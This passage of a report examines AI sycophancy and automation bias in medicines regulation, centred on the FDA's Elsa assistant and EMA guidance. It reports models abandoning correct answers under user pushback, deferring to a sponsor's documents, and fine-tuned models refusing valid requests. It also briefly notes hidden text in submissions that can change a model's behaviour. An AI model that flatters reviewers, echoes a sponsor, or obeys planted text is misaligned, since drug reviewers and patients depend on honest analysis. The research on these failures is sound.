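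Its ranking of companies contradicts the medical one. Anthropic's models gave way in 8 percent of runs in the first set of scenes and 7 percent in the second, OpenAI's in 30 and 38 percent, and Google's in 25 and 44 percent. Claude models of the 4.5 generation, which dropped most of their diagnoses in the medical conversations, held their position in all of these scenes. Much of the difference between companies in the second set comes from one scene, in which a student who is leaving nursing school asks the model to be happy for her. Parikh counts an apology for having warned her as giving way, though a reader could reasonably call it tact.

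*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) helps to explain why such rankings conflict. Huang and Zhang replayed the same conversations with and without one line of pushback, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Across ten models judging moral dilemmas, there was almost no correlation between how far a model moved when the user stated the opposite opinion and how far it moved when the user merely disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 13 and 22, and Claude Opus 5 did not move under either.

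Some of the models also answered arithmetic problems, where changing an answer can be right or wrong. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and corrected its mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing any work, and in response to a fairly confident opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones. A single sycophancy score would not distinguish between these two behaviours.

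The Gemini results matter most for the FDA because Gemini is now Elsa's main model. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered trivia questions wrong no more often when a self-described expert endorsed a wrong answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, found Gemini 3 Flash Preview the most robust of five models. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash was among the three models whose answers to the moral dilemmas shifted most in response to a stated opinion, although its arithmetic answers barely shifted.

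| Task | Gemini models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a case report | 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Kept 81 to 94% of answers after four pushbacks |
| Yes/no/maybe on research abstracts | 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Kept 35 to 50% |
| Trivia with a wrong suggestion | 3.1 Pro | No increase in wrong answers |
| Arithmetic | 3.5 Flash | Barely moved |
| Moral dilemmas | 3.5 Flash | Among the three most easily moved |
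| Insistent users in everyday scenes | Ten Google models | Gave way in 25% and 44% of runs |

Gemini seems to keep its answer when that answer can be checked, and to defer more to the user when the question calls for judgement. A drug review includes both kinds of question. A reviewer's opinion is more likely to sway Gemini on whether two unexplained liver injuries outweigh the relief of arthritis than on the date a patient started an antibiotic. The FDA has not said which Gemini version Elsa uses, and Elsa's standing instructions could make it more or less likely to agree with the reviewer.

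### Resisting the user but not the document

A model that does not defer to its user can still defer to a source. Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. The verified source overturned between 45 and 88 percent of correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most of them it had more effect than the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the exception and did not change its answers in either case.

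The two kinds of deference also seem to work differently inside a model. In Qwen3.5, an open model, the researchers found one pattern of internal activity linked to endorsements by sources and another linked to endorsements by users. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user pattern cut agreement with a wrong user by 42 points and with a wrong source by 11.

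A model that passes a sycophancy test may therefore still defer to the sponsor's Clinical Overview, so a regulator would need to test for both kinds of deference. The experiment used trivia and an explicit claim that the source was verified. A Clinical Overview makes no such claim about itself, but a search tool that labels its results "official submission document" might give the sponsor's text similar authority.

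### Training a small model to disagree

Agencies that run small models on their own servers, as Sweden's does, could try to train them out of the habit of agreeing with the person asking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to do this. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

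Nearly all the methods for sycophancy (98 percent) had the model generate its own non-sycophantic answers and then trained it on them. The researchers scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

In two runs on sycophancy with the full set of tools, the best methods closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score, averaged over several tests. A 29 percent improvement of this kind would raise a score of 60 out of 100 to about 72. The leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

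This was a useful gain for half an hour of training, but most of the problem remained. The researchers rejected methods that damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. Those checks might not reveal whether a model had started rejecting correct objections, or refusing valid requests as the fine-tuned models did in the drug-name experiment. A regulator would have to test for both before using such a model.

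### Three ways to ask about the liver injuries

In the invented arthritis trial, a paracetamol overdose explains one liver injury. The statin does not explain another, and the antibiotic does not explain the third, for which the hepatitis results are missing. Three reviewers might ask about these patients as follows:

- Neutral: "For each of the three patients, what do the case report forms show about the cause of the liver injury?"
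- Leaning to approval: "We think the other medicines explain all three liver injuries. Please write the paragraph on liver safety."
- Leaning to refusal: "I am very sure this drug damages the liver. Please explain why all three injuries count against it."

The evidence is the same each time, so all three answers should classify the patients the same way. The neutral wording directs the assistant to the records and gives it no opinion from the person asking to agree with. The file still contains the sponsor's opinion, so the assistant could still defer to the company.

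The approval wording combines two features that were risky in the experiments. Like the letter about drug names, it is a request for text that assumes a false claim is true. It also uses "we". Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models with 21 ways of expressing an opinion. Presenting a wrong answer as a shared view lowered accuracy the most, from 57 to 28 percent. However, their prompt ended "What do we think the answer is?", and a model could have taken this literally and repeated the view it had just read, so the real effect of "we" may be smaller.

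The refusal wording relies on confidence. Seo and colleagues also found confidence influential, and opinions that users stated hesitantly had the least effect. A sycophantic assistant might leave out the overdose and also treat the missing hepatitis results as negative.

The reviewer's opinion would probably matter most in the case of the patient on the antibiotic, because the records don't settle it and Guo and colleagues found that models switch answers more often when they are uncertain. The overdose should be harder to explain away, although models also gave up answers they had been unanimous on.

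Testers could run each wording 100 times on the same file. If 90 of the neutral drafts asked for the hepatitis results but only 50 of the approval drafts did, the approval wording would have suppressed the request in 40 percent of drafts. Repeating the neutral set would show how much of that difference was chance. The testers would have to change "we", the confident tone and the opinion itself one at a time to find out which was responsible.

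### Whether experts ask better questions

One objection to all these experiments is that drug reviewers differ from the users in them. A trained pharmacologist is unlikely to insist on an arithmetic error such as 5 × 9 = 54, and would probably ask what the records show before stating a conclusion. The FDA also spent a year teaching its reviewers to write prompts.

Some evidence supports the objection. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on how sycophantic chatbots affect novices, the researchers told participants to begin each question with their own hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that some participants would not naturally have done this, so the setup may have exaggerated the problem. They also found that people who used language models more often were less affected.

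Other results suggest that models could defer more to experts. Experts make plausible suggestions, and Guo and colleagues found that models yield more readily to plausible wrong answers than to far-fetched ones. Experts also give reasons, and in Kim and Khashabi's experiment, a formal rebuttal was more than twice as persuasive with full reasoning as without it. Flawed reasoning could also be persuasive.

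Stating one's expertise seems to matter less than these habits. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy varied by at most two percentage points depending on whether users called themselves experts. Attributing the claim to someone else had more effect. Guo and colleagues found that models generally switched answers more often when told that "the attending physician" favoured the new one. A reviewer who writes that the division director considers the injuries unrelated to the drug may therefore get a more deferential draft than one who mentions twenty years of experience in hepatology.

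Agreeing with an expert does less harm on average than agreeing with a novice, because the expert is right more often. If a reviewer is right in nine out of ten disagreements with the assistant, an assistant that always defers will be right nine times out of ten. But it will be useless in the tenth case, when the reviewer is wrong and most needs a second opinion.

No published study appears to have examined the questions that drug reviewers type into AI tools. If the FDA records the prompts that staff give Elsa, it could count how many state a conclusion before asking for an analysis. It could then rerun a sample of those prompts without the conclusion and compare the drafts.

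## Experiments on people who accept a machine's errors

A deferential draft can skew a drug decision only if the reviewer fails to correct it. The FDA relies on its reviewers to verify what Elsa produces. AHRQ, a research agency in the same government department, cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Researchers have tested this mainly on doctors who diagnose patients or read scans, and nobody appears to have tested it on drug reviewers.

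### Wrong output and silence

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's incorrect output. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

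Deferring to a machine can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. These errors are harder to catch because there is no false sentence to check.

A deferential account of the invented arthritis trial can lead to both errors. A reviewer who believes that the statin injured the second patient has accepted a wrong output. That patient then no longer appears on the list of possible Hy's Law cases, so the reviewer gets no warning to follow up.

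### Doctors given deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references.

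The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see the model's recommendations unaltered. The other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then graded the physicians' reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
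|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received good advice in the other three cases. If both did equally well in those, the whole gap comes from the three cases with errors, where first-choice accuracy would be 2 × 76.1 − 90.5, or about 62 percent. That is nearly 29 points lower than with good advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice. Even at 62 percent, though, the physicians usually reached the right diagnosis despite the error.

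The trial cannot show whether participants given wrong advice would have done better without AI. Everyone had access to the model, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit the other group got from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

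Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the trial also had no untrained group. The trial therefore cannot show whether the course helped, or how much. The FDA also trains its reviewers, and it can conclude only that people with such training may still accept a machine's errors.

An error rate of one in two is also far from what people see in normal use. Frequent errors give a careful user more chances to become suspicious, so people might trust a tool more if it is usually right. ChatGPT-4o's age matters less here than in tests of the models themselves, because the researchers planted the errors.

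### Radiologists with more and less experience

Senior reviewers might be less likely to accept a wrong draft. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of experience among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

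| Readers | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were about twice as likely as the others to judge the mammogram correctly, but they still misjudged more than half of those mammograms.

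The drop probably exaggerates the harm. The two columns of percentages cover different mammograms, and correct suggestions may have raised the scores in one column. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer mistakes and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

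The ten correct suggestions at the start probably have a parallel in drug review. Most statements in a submission are true, so an assistant that summarises them will usually be right. A reviewer who checks ten of its statements and finds no mistake has some reason to skip the eleventh, which could be about the cause of a liver injury.

In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. A colleague's summary could mislead a drug reviewer just as easily. But an agency's assistant can give the same wrong account to everyone working on a drug, while a colleague usually briefs only a few people.

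### Cancers that the AI did not mark

The best measurement of errors of omission also comes from breast screening. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from England's screening programme examine 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later the readers examined them again with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed.

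The readers found a median of 71 percent of those 14 cancers without AI and 39 percent with it, a drop from about ten cancers to between five and six. They had a median of 14 years in the job, so inexperience does not explain the drop. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their gaze also settled on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

When the tool's error was a false alarm, however, readers were more accurate with AI than without it. They correctly cleared 39 percent of the 14 cancer-free cases in which the tool wrongly marked areas, up from 21 percent without AI. The researchers suggest that readers may dismiss false alarms and that developers should focus on reducing missed cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

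Another possible explanation is that the readers had simply become more reluctant to call patients back by the second round. They all worked without AI first, and in the second round they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The study was also a small pilot, with far more AI errors than a clinic would see. In a different eye-tracking study, which RSNA describes, 12 radiologists spent longer on areas that contained real lesions and detected cancer more accurately when they had AI support. An AI tool seems to draw attention towards what it marks, which helps when the mark is right and may leave less attention for everything else.

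### Advice that fits an existing opinion

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied a different risk, that people accept advice selectively. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants did not follow the algorithm's prediction more than the expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias.

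The second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

The Dutch civil servants in their third experiment did not show selective adherence. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to the danger. The evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from ordinary participants, who resemble drug reviewers less closely than the civil servants do.

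A reviewer's prior opinion would more likely be about a class of drugs or a company's record than a person's ethnicity. If selective adherence extends to such opinions, a reviewer who expects an arthritis drug to be safe will accept a reassuring paragraph and check an alarming one. Models also tend to agree with opinions that users reveal, so a reviewer who reveals this expectation is more likely to receive a reassuring paragraph.

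### Trials that found no effect, or a benefit

People also ignore machines that are right, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes as algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate. Algorithm aversion may have affected a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases with ordinary references, and half of them also had GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

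*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in physicians' performance. The 2026 study itself tested a voice assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, and it also reported a sign of overreliance.

Outside the laboratory, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments by comparing the notes of physicians who had its help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against occasional deference, since a few wrong assessments could enter the notes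 without changing the overall pattern.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers reviewed an opinion from either an AI system or a human colleague, and they seemed to trust the AI less. When the opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8 percent against 85.0 percent) because it raised more false alarms.

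The largest trial, Sweden's MASAI, enrolled nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and required 44 percent fewer readings. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that the radiologists were not missing more of the dangerous ones.

Sánchez suggests why AI helped more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, drug reviewers should benefit most from output like a list of patients whose ALT and bilirubin exceeded the limits, since each entry takes seconds to confirm, while a paragraph on what caused the injuries would be riskier because it is harder to check.

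Explanations might make a model's output easier to check, but the evidence conflicts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with radiology cases, physicians corrected more of a model's errors when it explained its reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites other findings that explanations did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong advice. In drug review, an explanation taken from the sponsor could easily increase trust in wrong advice too.

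### Loss of skill

Reviewers who let an AI assistant read records for them could become worse at reading records themselves. Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, calls this "regulatory deskilling" and warns that it could weaken reviewers' ability to notice errors on their own. Nobody has measured this effect at a regulator. People usually cite a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence for it.

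The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards, about 39 fewer patients than at the earlier rate. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex.

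A comment published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). The researchers were more cautious, concluding that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection in colonoscopies done without AI, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network.

The caution is justified, because nobody randomised the patients. The doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, a habit that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

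*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view and calls the results a reassuring signal. Doctors might plausibly learn from AI, since each correct mark shows them an adenoma they could have missed.

Losing unaided skill would matter mainly when the assistant was unavailable or wrong. In a separate randomised trial, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, a bigger change than the fall in Poland. Drug reviewers could lose skill at comparing a sponsor's narrative with a patient's record, which they would need most when the assistant's output followed the narrative. New staff may differ from the Polish doctors, who had learned to work without AI before using it.

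### How drug review differs

Drug reviewers have far more time than the people in these experiments. The physicians in Qazi's study had about 12 minutes per patient, while an FDA review lasts months, so a reviewer who is misled early can still find the contradiction weeks later.

Reviewers also work in teams, so a statistician might notice something that the medical officer overlooked. But teams divide the work, and perhaps only one person will open the case report form of the patient on the statin. If the others get their summary of liver safety from the same assistant, they are likely to share the error.

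The requirement to give written reasons probably helps. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions. The benefit could shrink if the assistant drafts the reasons too. A reviewer will probably look up when a patient started taking a statin if they have to explain in their own words why it caused an injury, but may only check that the explanation reads well if they are editing a finished one.

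Other features of drug review increase the risk. The same paper links overreliance to complex tasks and time pressure, and drug reviewers do complex work under approval deadlines with many posts vacant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when output is harder to verify. Reviewers also get feedback slowly. Radiologists can often learn from a biopsy whether they were right, but no placebo-controlled trial settled whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks until more than five years after its approval.

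### How many serious flaws would be missed

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an assistant's errors and a reviewer's reliance combine. Suppose an assistant flags a share *a* of the serious flaws in submissions, and the reviewer catches every flaw it flags. Of the flaws it does not flag, the reviewer catches a share *h*. The share that both miss is

missed = (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

A reviewer working alone catches 80 percent of flaws and misses 20 percent.

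| Situation | *a* | *h* | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | n/a | 80% | 20% |
| Good assistant, reviewer as careful as before | 70% | 80% | 6% |
| Good assistant, reviewer relies on it | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Deferential assistant, reviewer as careful as before | 30% | 80% | 14% |
| Deferential assistant, reviewer relies on it | 30% | 50% | 35% |

A reviewer who relies on the good assistant misses more than twice as many flaws as one who uses it carefully, but still fewer than a reviewer with no assistant. The deferential assistant, which accepts the sponsor's explanation for many of the flaws, also helps a reviewer who stays careful. But when the reviewer relies on the deferential assistant, 35 percent of flaws go undetected, far more than if the agency had no assistant.

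An assistant does harm when *h* falls below

*h** = (0.8 − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

This threshold is about 33 percent for the good assistant and about 71 percent for the deferential one. A reviewer who starts at 80 percent can become much less careful before the good assistant makes things worse, but a fairly small drop is enough with the deferential one. Deference therefore removes most of the margin that would protect an agency from its reviewers' automation bias.

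In the breast-screening study by Taib and colleagues, readers found 39 percent of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 71 percent on their own. If *h* fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 80 to about 44 percent. Reviewers would then miss about 17 percent of flaws with the good assistant and 39 percent with the deferential one. *h* might stay higher because reviewers work for weeks and give written reasons. It could rise above 80 percent if they used the time they saved to examine the patient records. At 90 percent, reviewers with the good assistant would miss only 3 percent of flaws.

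The formula assumes that reviewers catch every flagged flaw, which is optimistic given how little Goh's physicians gained from GPT-4. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses one flag in ten, the good assistant leaves another 7 percent of flaws (0.7 × 0.1) uncorrected. With *h* at 50 percent, the total rises from 15 to 22 percent, slightly worse than with no assistant. According to Medical Economics, a 2026 essay in JAMA goes further and argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI together. In drug review, this would apply only if the assistant found flaws more reliably than reviewers do.

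The careful-reviewer rows in the table also assume that the flaws the assistant misses are no harder to spot than the rest. Suppose there are 100 flaws, of which the reviewer alone would miss 20 and the good assistant fails to flag 30. If all 20 are among those 30, the reviewer catches only ten of the 30, even without relying on the assistant at all. The total caught is then 80, the same as without the assistant. This could happen with a deferential assistant, because a sponsor's explanation that persuades a model may persuade a person for the same reasons.

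Reviewers could not easily tell from daily use whether *a* was 70 or 30 percent. Before anyone had evaluated it independently, hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked the model against more than 38,000 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Clinicians had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not count the patients it missed.

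## Safeguards in force and proposed

Medicines regulators have mostly relied on general advice that staff should check a model's output. Neither the European Medicines Agency (EMA) nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appears to have published a rule on AI deference to sponsors, or the results of any test for it. Hospitals learned how many sepsis cases their warning model missed only after researchers tested it against complete records.

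### The European principles of 2024

EMA and the heads of the national agencies issued *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* on 29 August 2024. It contains twelve recommendations for staff and four for their agencies, none of them binding.

Staff should "avoid automation bias and keep a healthy scepticism", and check an output more closely when a mistake could do more harm. They should word prompts carefully, partly because a biased prompt can produce a biased answer. When they ask for a summary, they should tell the model to use only the supplied text and to quote exact sentences, so they can find them in the document.

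Like Elsa's forced citations, exact quotation helps expose fabricated text but does little against deference. In the hypothetical arthritis trial, an assistant could accurately quote the sponsor's explanation for the three liver injuries without questioning it. The advice would be stronger if it also required staff to ask for a quotation from the patient's record alongside each quotation from the sponsor.

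EMA asks staff only to "consider disclosing" when a text is "mostly the result of an LLM" (large language model). An assessor who rewrites half of a generated paragraph would not have to consider it, although the model's conclusion about the liver injuries might remain. EMA also tells staff to redraft any output that contains information new to them, to avoid plagiarism. This would remove the model's wording but keep its conclusion, which makes the source harder to trace.

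EMA warns that documents can contain hidden text that changes a model's behaviour when someone pastes them into a prompt. In drug review, the documents come from a company that wants a particular outcome. There is no public evidence that any sponsor has tried this, and a company caught doing it would risk far more than one application. Still, agencies could screen files for hidden text with little effort before giving them to a model.

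EMA also wants staff to report severely biased or erroneous outputs. Its example is a summary that turns criticism into support when describing a meeting about a contract dispute. A deferential summary of the aducanumab file would distort the statistician's objection in much the same way. If the national agencies pooled these reports, they would have the first real data on how often the errors occur, though only for those that somebody noticed.

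The principles predate most of the tools that European assessors now use. In an announcement reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), EMA called them a living document that it would update regularly. In June 2026, EMA's web page on AI still presented them and listed no newer version. Training has moved faster. EMA reports that general courses on AI reached staff across the network in early 2026.

### Asking a model to confirm its own answer

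One of the European recommendations is to "ask the LLM to confirm its own answer". Experiments on sycophancy give some reason to doubt this advice, because many models abandoned correct answers when a user merely sounded confused. *Not One Belief* (2026) also reports that, on short factual questions, models dropped correct answers when challenged without new information, while neither challenging them nor asking again fixed wrong ones. On that evidence, asking for confirmation does not help and may do harm.

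Other recent work gives the advice more support. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model can't finish its reasoning, giving in to the user and correcting its own mistakes look like the same tendency to change answers. When the model has room to reason, the two become distinct and self-correction is the larger effect. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) likewise reports that the maximum reasoning setting turns deferential answers into correct ones. Some of the alarming results on pushback may therefore come from tests that forced models to answer briefly.

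The test closest to regulatory work gave mixed results. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems, five of them purpose-built assistants, on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. In the harder version, each question followed a nine-turn conversation, and the user then told the system that its answer might contain hallucinations and invited it to think again. The share of fully correct answers fell by 0.3 to 4.3 percentage points for six systems and rose by 4.6 and 5.8 points for the other two, which had started among the weaker ones. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that the challenge helped where the first answer was poor. The long conversation may also have affected the scores, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

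Each question in these studies has a correct answer that the model could find or work out, but a deferential paragraph presents a different problem. If an assistant took its account of the liver injuries from the Clinical Overview and a reviewer asks it to confirm that account, it may consult the Overview again and find the same explanation. A better follow-up would direct it to different evidence, for example, "List anything in the three case report forms that conflicts with this paragraph." EMA could recommend a follow-up like this instead, at no cost.

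### What the FDA does to check Elsa

The FDA states that human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation" in its assistant, Elsa. This claim was more plausible when reviewers uploaded each document themselves. When Elsa searches a submission itself, a reviewer who wants to verify the inputs has to find any relevant pages the search missed, which is the work the search was meant to do.

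According to RAPS (2025), Elsa also displays warnings that it is an assistive tool and not a "decision maker", that human experts must make all regulatory decisions, and that staff should verify its responses. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's AI chief, told RAPS that the FDA had added training, guidance and pop-up messages. These measures are sensible but probably weak, because planted errors lowered the physicians' scores in Qazi's trial even though they had been trained to evaluate a model's answers.

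Traceable retrieval is more promising. Turow reports that Elsa's engineers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a model to databases, which keeps an audit trail of the data the model draws on. Officials presented this mainly as a way to protect confidential data and make answers verifiable. It could also easily expose one form of deference, which is relying on the applicant's summary instead of the underlying data. If the log for a paragraph on liver injuries lists the Clinical Overview but no case report forms, a team leader can send the paragraph back without reading the data. The agency has not said whether reviewers or their managers can see these logs.

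A retrieval log shows which sources the model retrieved but not how it weighed them. Rodman, an expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*, warned that retrieval might reduce hallucinations overall but "make those remaining hallucinations harder to spot". A fluent paragraph with accurate links looks trustworthy, so a reviewer has less reason to check whether it omits a relevant source.

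The agency's other technical safeguard is REN Bench, an automated system that checks model outputs against the FDA's own datasets. Turow's account of a conference in May 2026 appears to be the only public description, and it gives no scores, tasks or pass marks. Whether REN Bench could detect deference depends on where its correct answers come from. Suppose a sponsor reports no unexplained liver injuries in a trial, but FDA reviewers find some. If the correct answer came from the reviewers' finished assessments, an assistant that repeated the sponsor's count would fail. If it came from the sponsor's summary tables, that assistant would pass, and one that found the injuries itself would lose marks.

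Tools built for a specialist purpose still need such tests. In Virgolin and colleagues' AI Act experiment, only two of the five purpose-built assistants consistently beat the general-purpose systems used for comparison.

### The federal memorandum on high-impact AI

The strictest American rules on government AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, binding or significant effect on areas including human health and safety.

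For such uses, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment and monitor it afterwards
- write an impact assessment and have it examined by someone in the agency who did not work on the system
- train the people who operate the system and arrange suitable human oversight
- give people affected by a decision access to human review and, where appropriate, an appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public

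Several of these would help limit deference. An agency without access to a commercial model's code must still test the model by submitting queries and examining the answers, which is how a sycophancy test works. The impact assessment must also state when the agency will reassess a system after a significant modification, meaning a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Replacing Claude with Gemini inside Elsa would probably have qualified as one.

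But these duties apply only if the agency classifies the tool as high-impact, and drug review is not on OMB's list of uses presumed to be so. The health care entry on that list covers medical devices, the diagnosis and treatment of patients, and insurance. The list is not exhaustive, so Elsa could still qualify under the general definition if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision. The FDA could say that its reviewers decide from the data and that Elsa only helps them find and summarise it. A critic could answer that if a reviewer relies on Elsa's account of three liver injuries and a director relies on the reviewer, Elsa's account is a principal basis for the decision, whoever signs it. OMB allows a high-impact classification even where a human oversees the decision, but it also notes that AI can form part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the result.

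The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, has interpreted "high-impact" AI narrowly. HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) commits the department to applying the memorandum's precautions to high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 and to stopping any tool that misses the deadline. The department also set up a governance board that must meet at least twice a year and planned a procedure for granting the waivers OMB allows. HHS classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses in 2025 as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. One belonged to the Administration for Children and Families and the other to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, so neither was the FDA's. The share was 36 percent at the Justice Department and 59 percent at Veterans Affairs.

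The department had presumed 13 uses to be high-impact, then reclassified them with explanations about two sentences long. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that in doing so the department seemed to be using the phrase "a principal basis" to avoid the safeguards. The small total could also have an innocent explanation, since FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* reports that more than half of the listed uses were still at the pilot stage or earlier. The list also predates Elsa's connection to the submission database, a change that strengthens the case for classifying Elsa as high-impact. The department's 2026 list will show whether the FDA agrees.

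### Rules for companies, and the EU's AI Act

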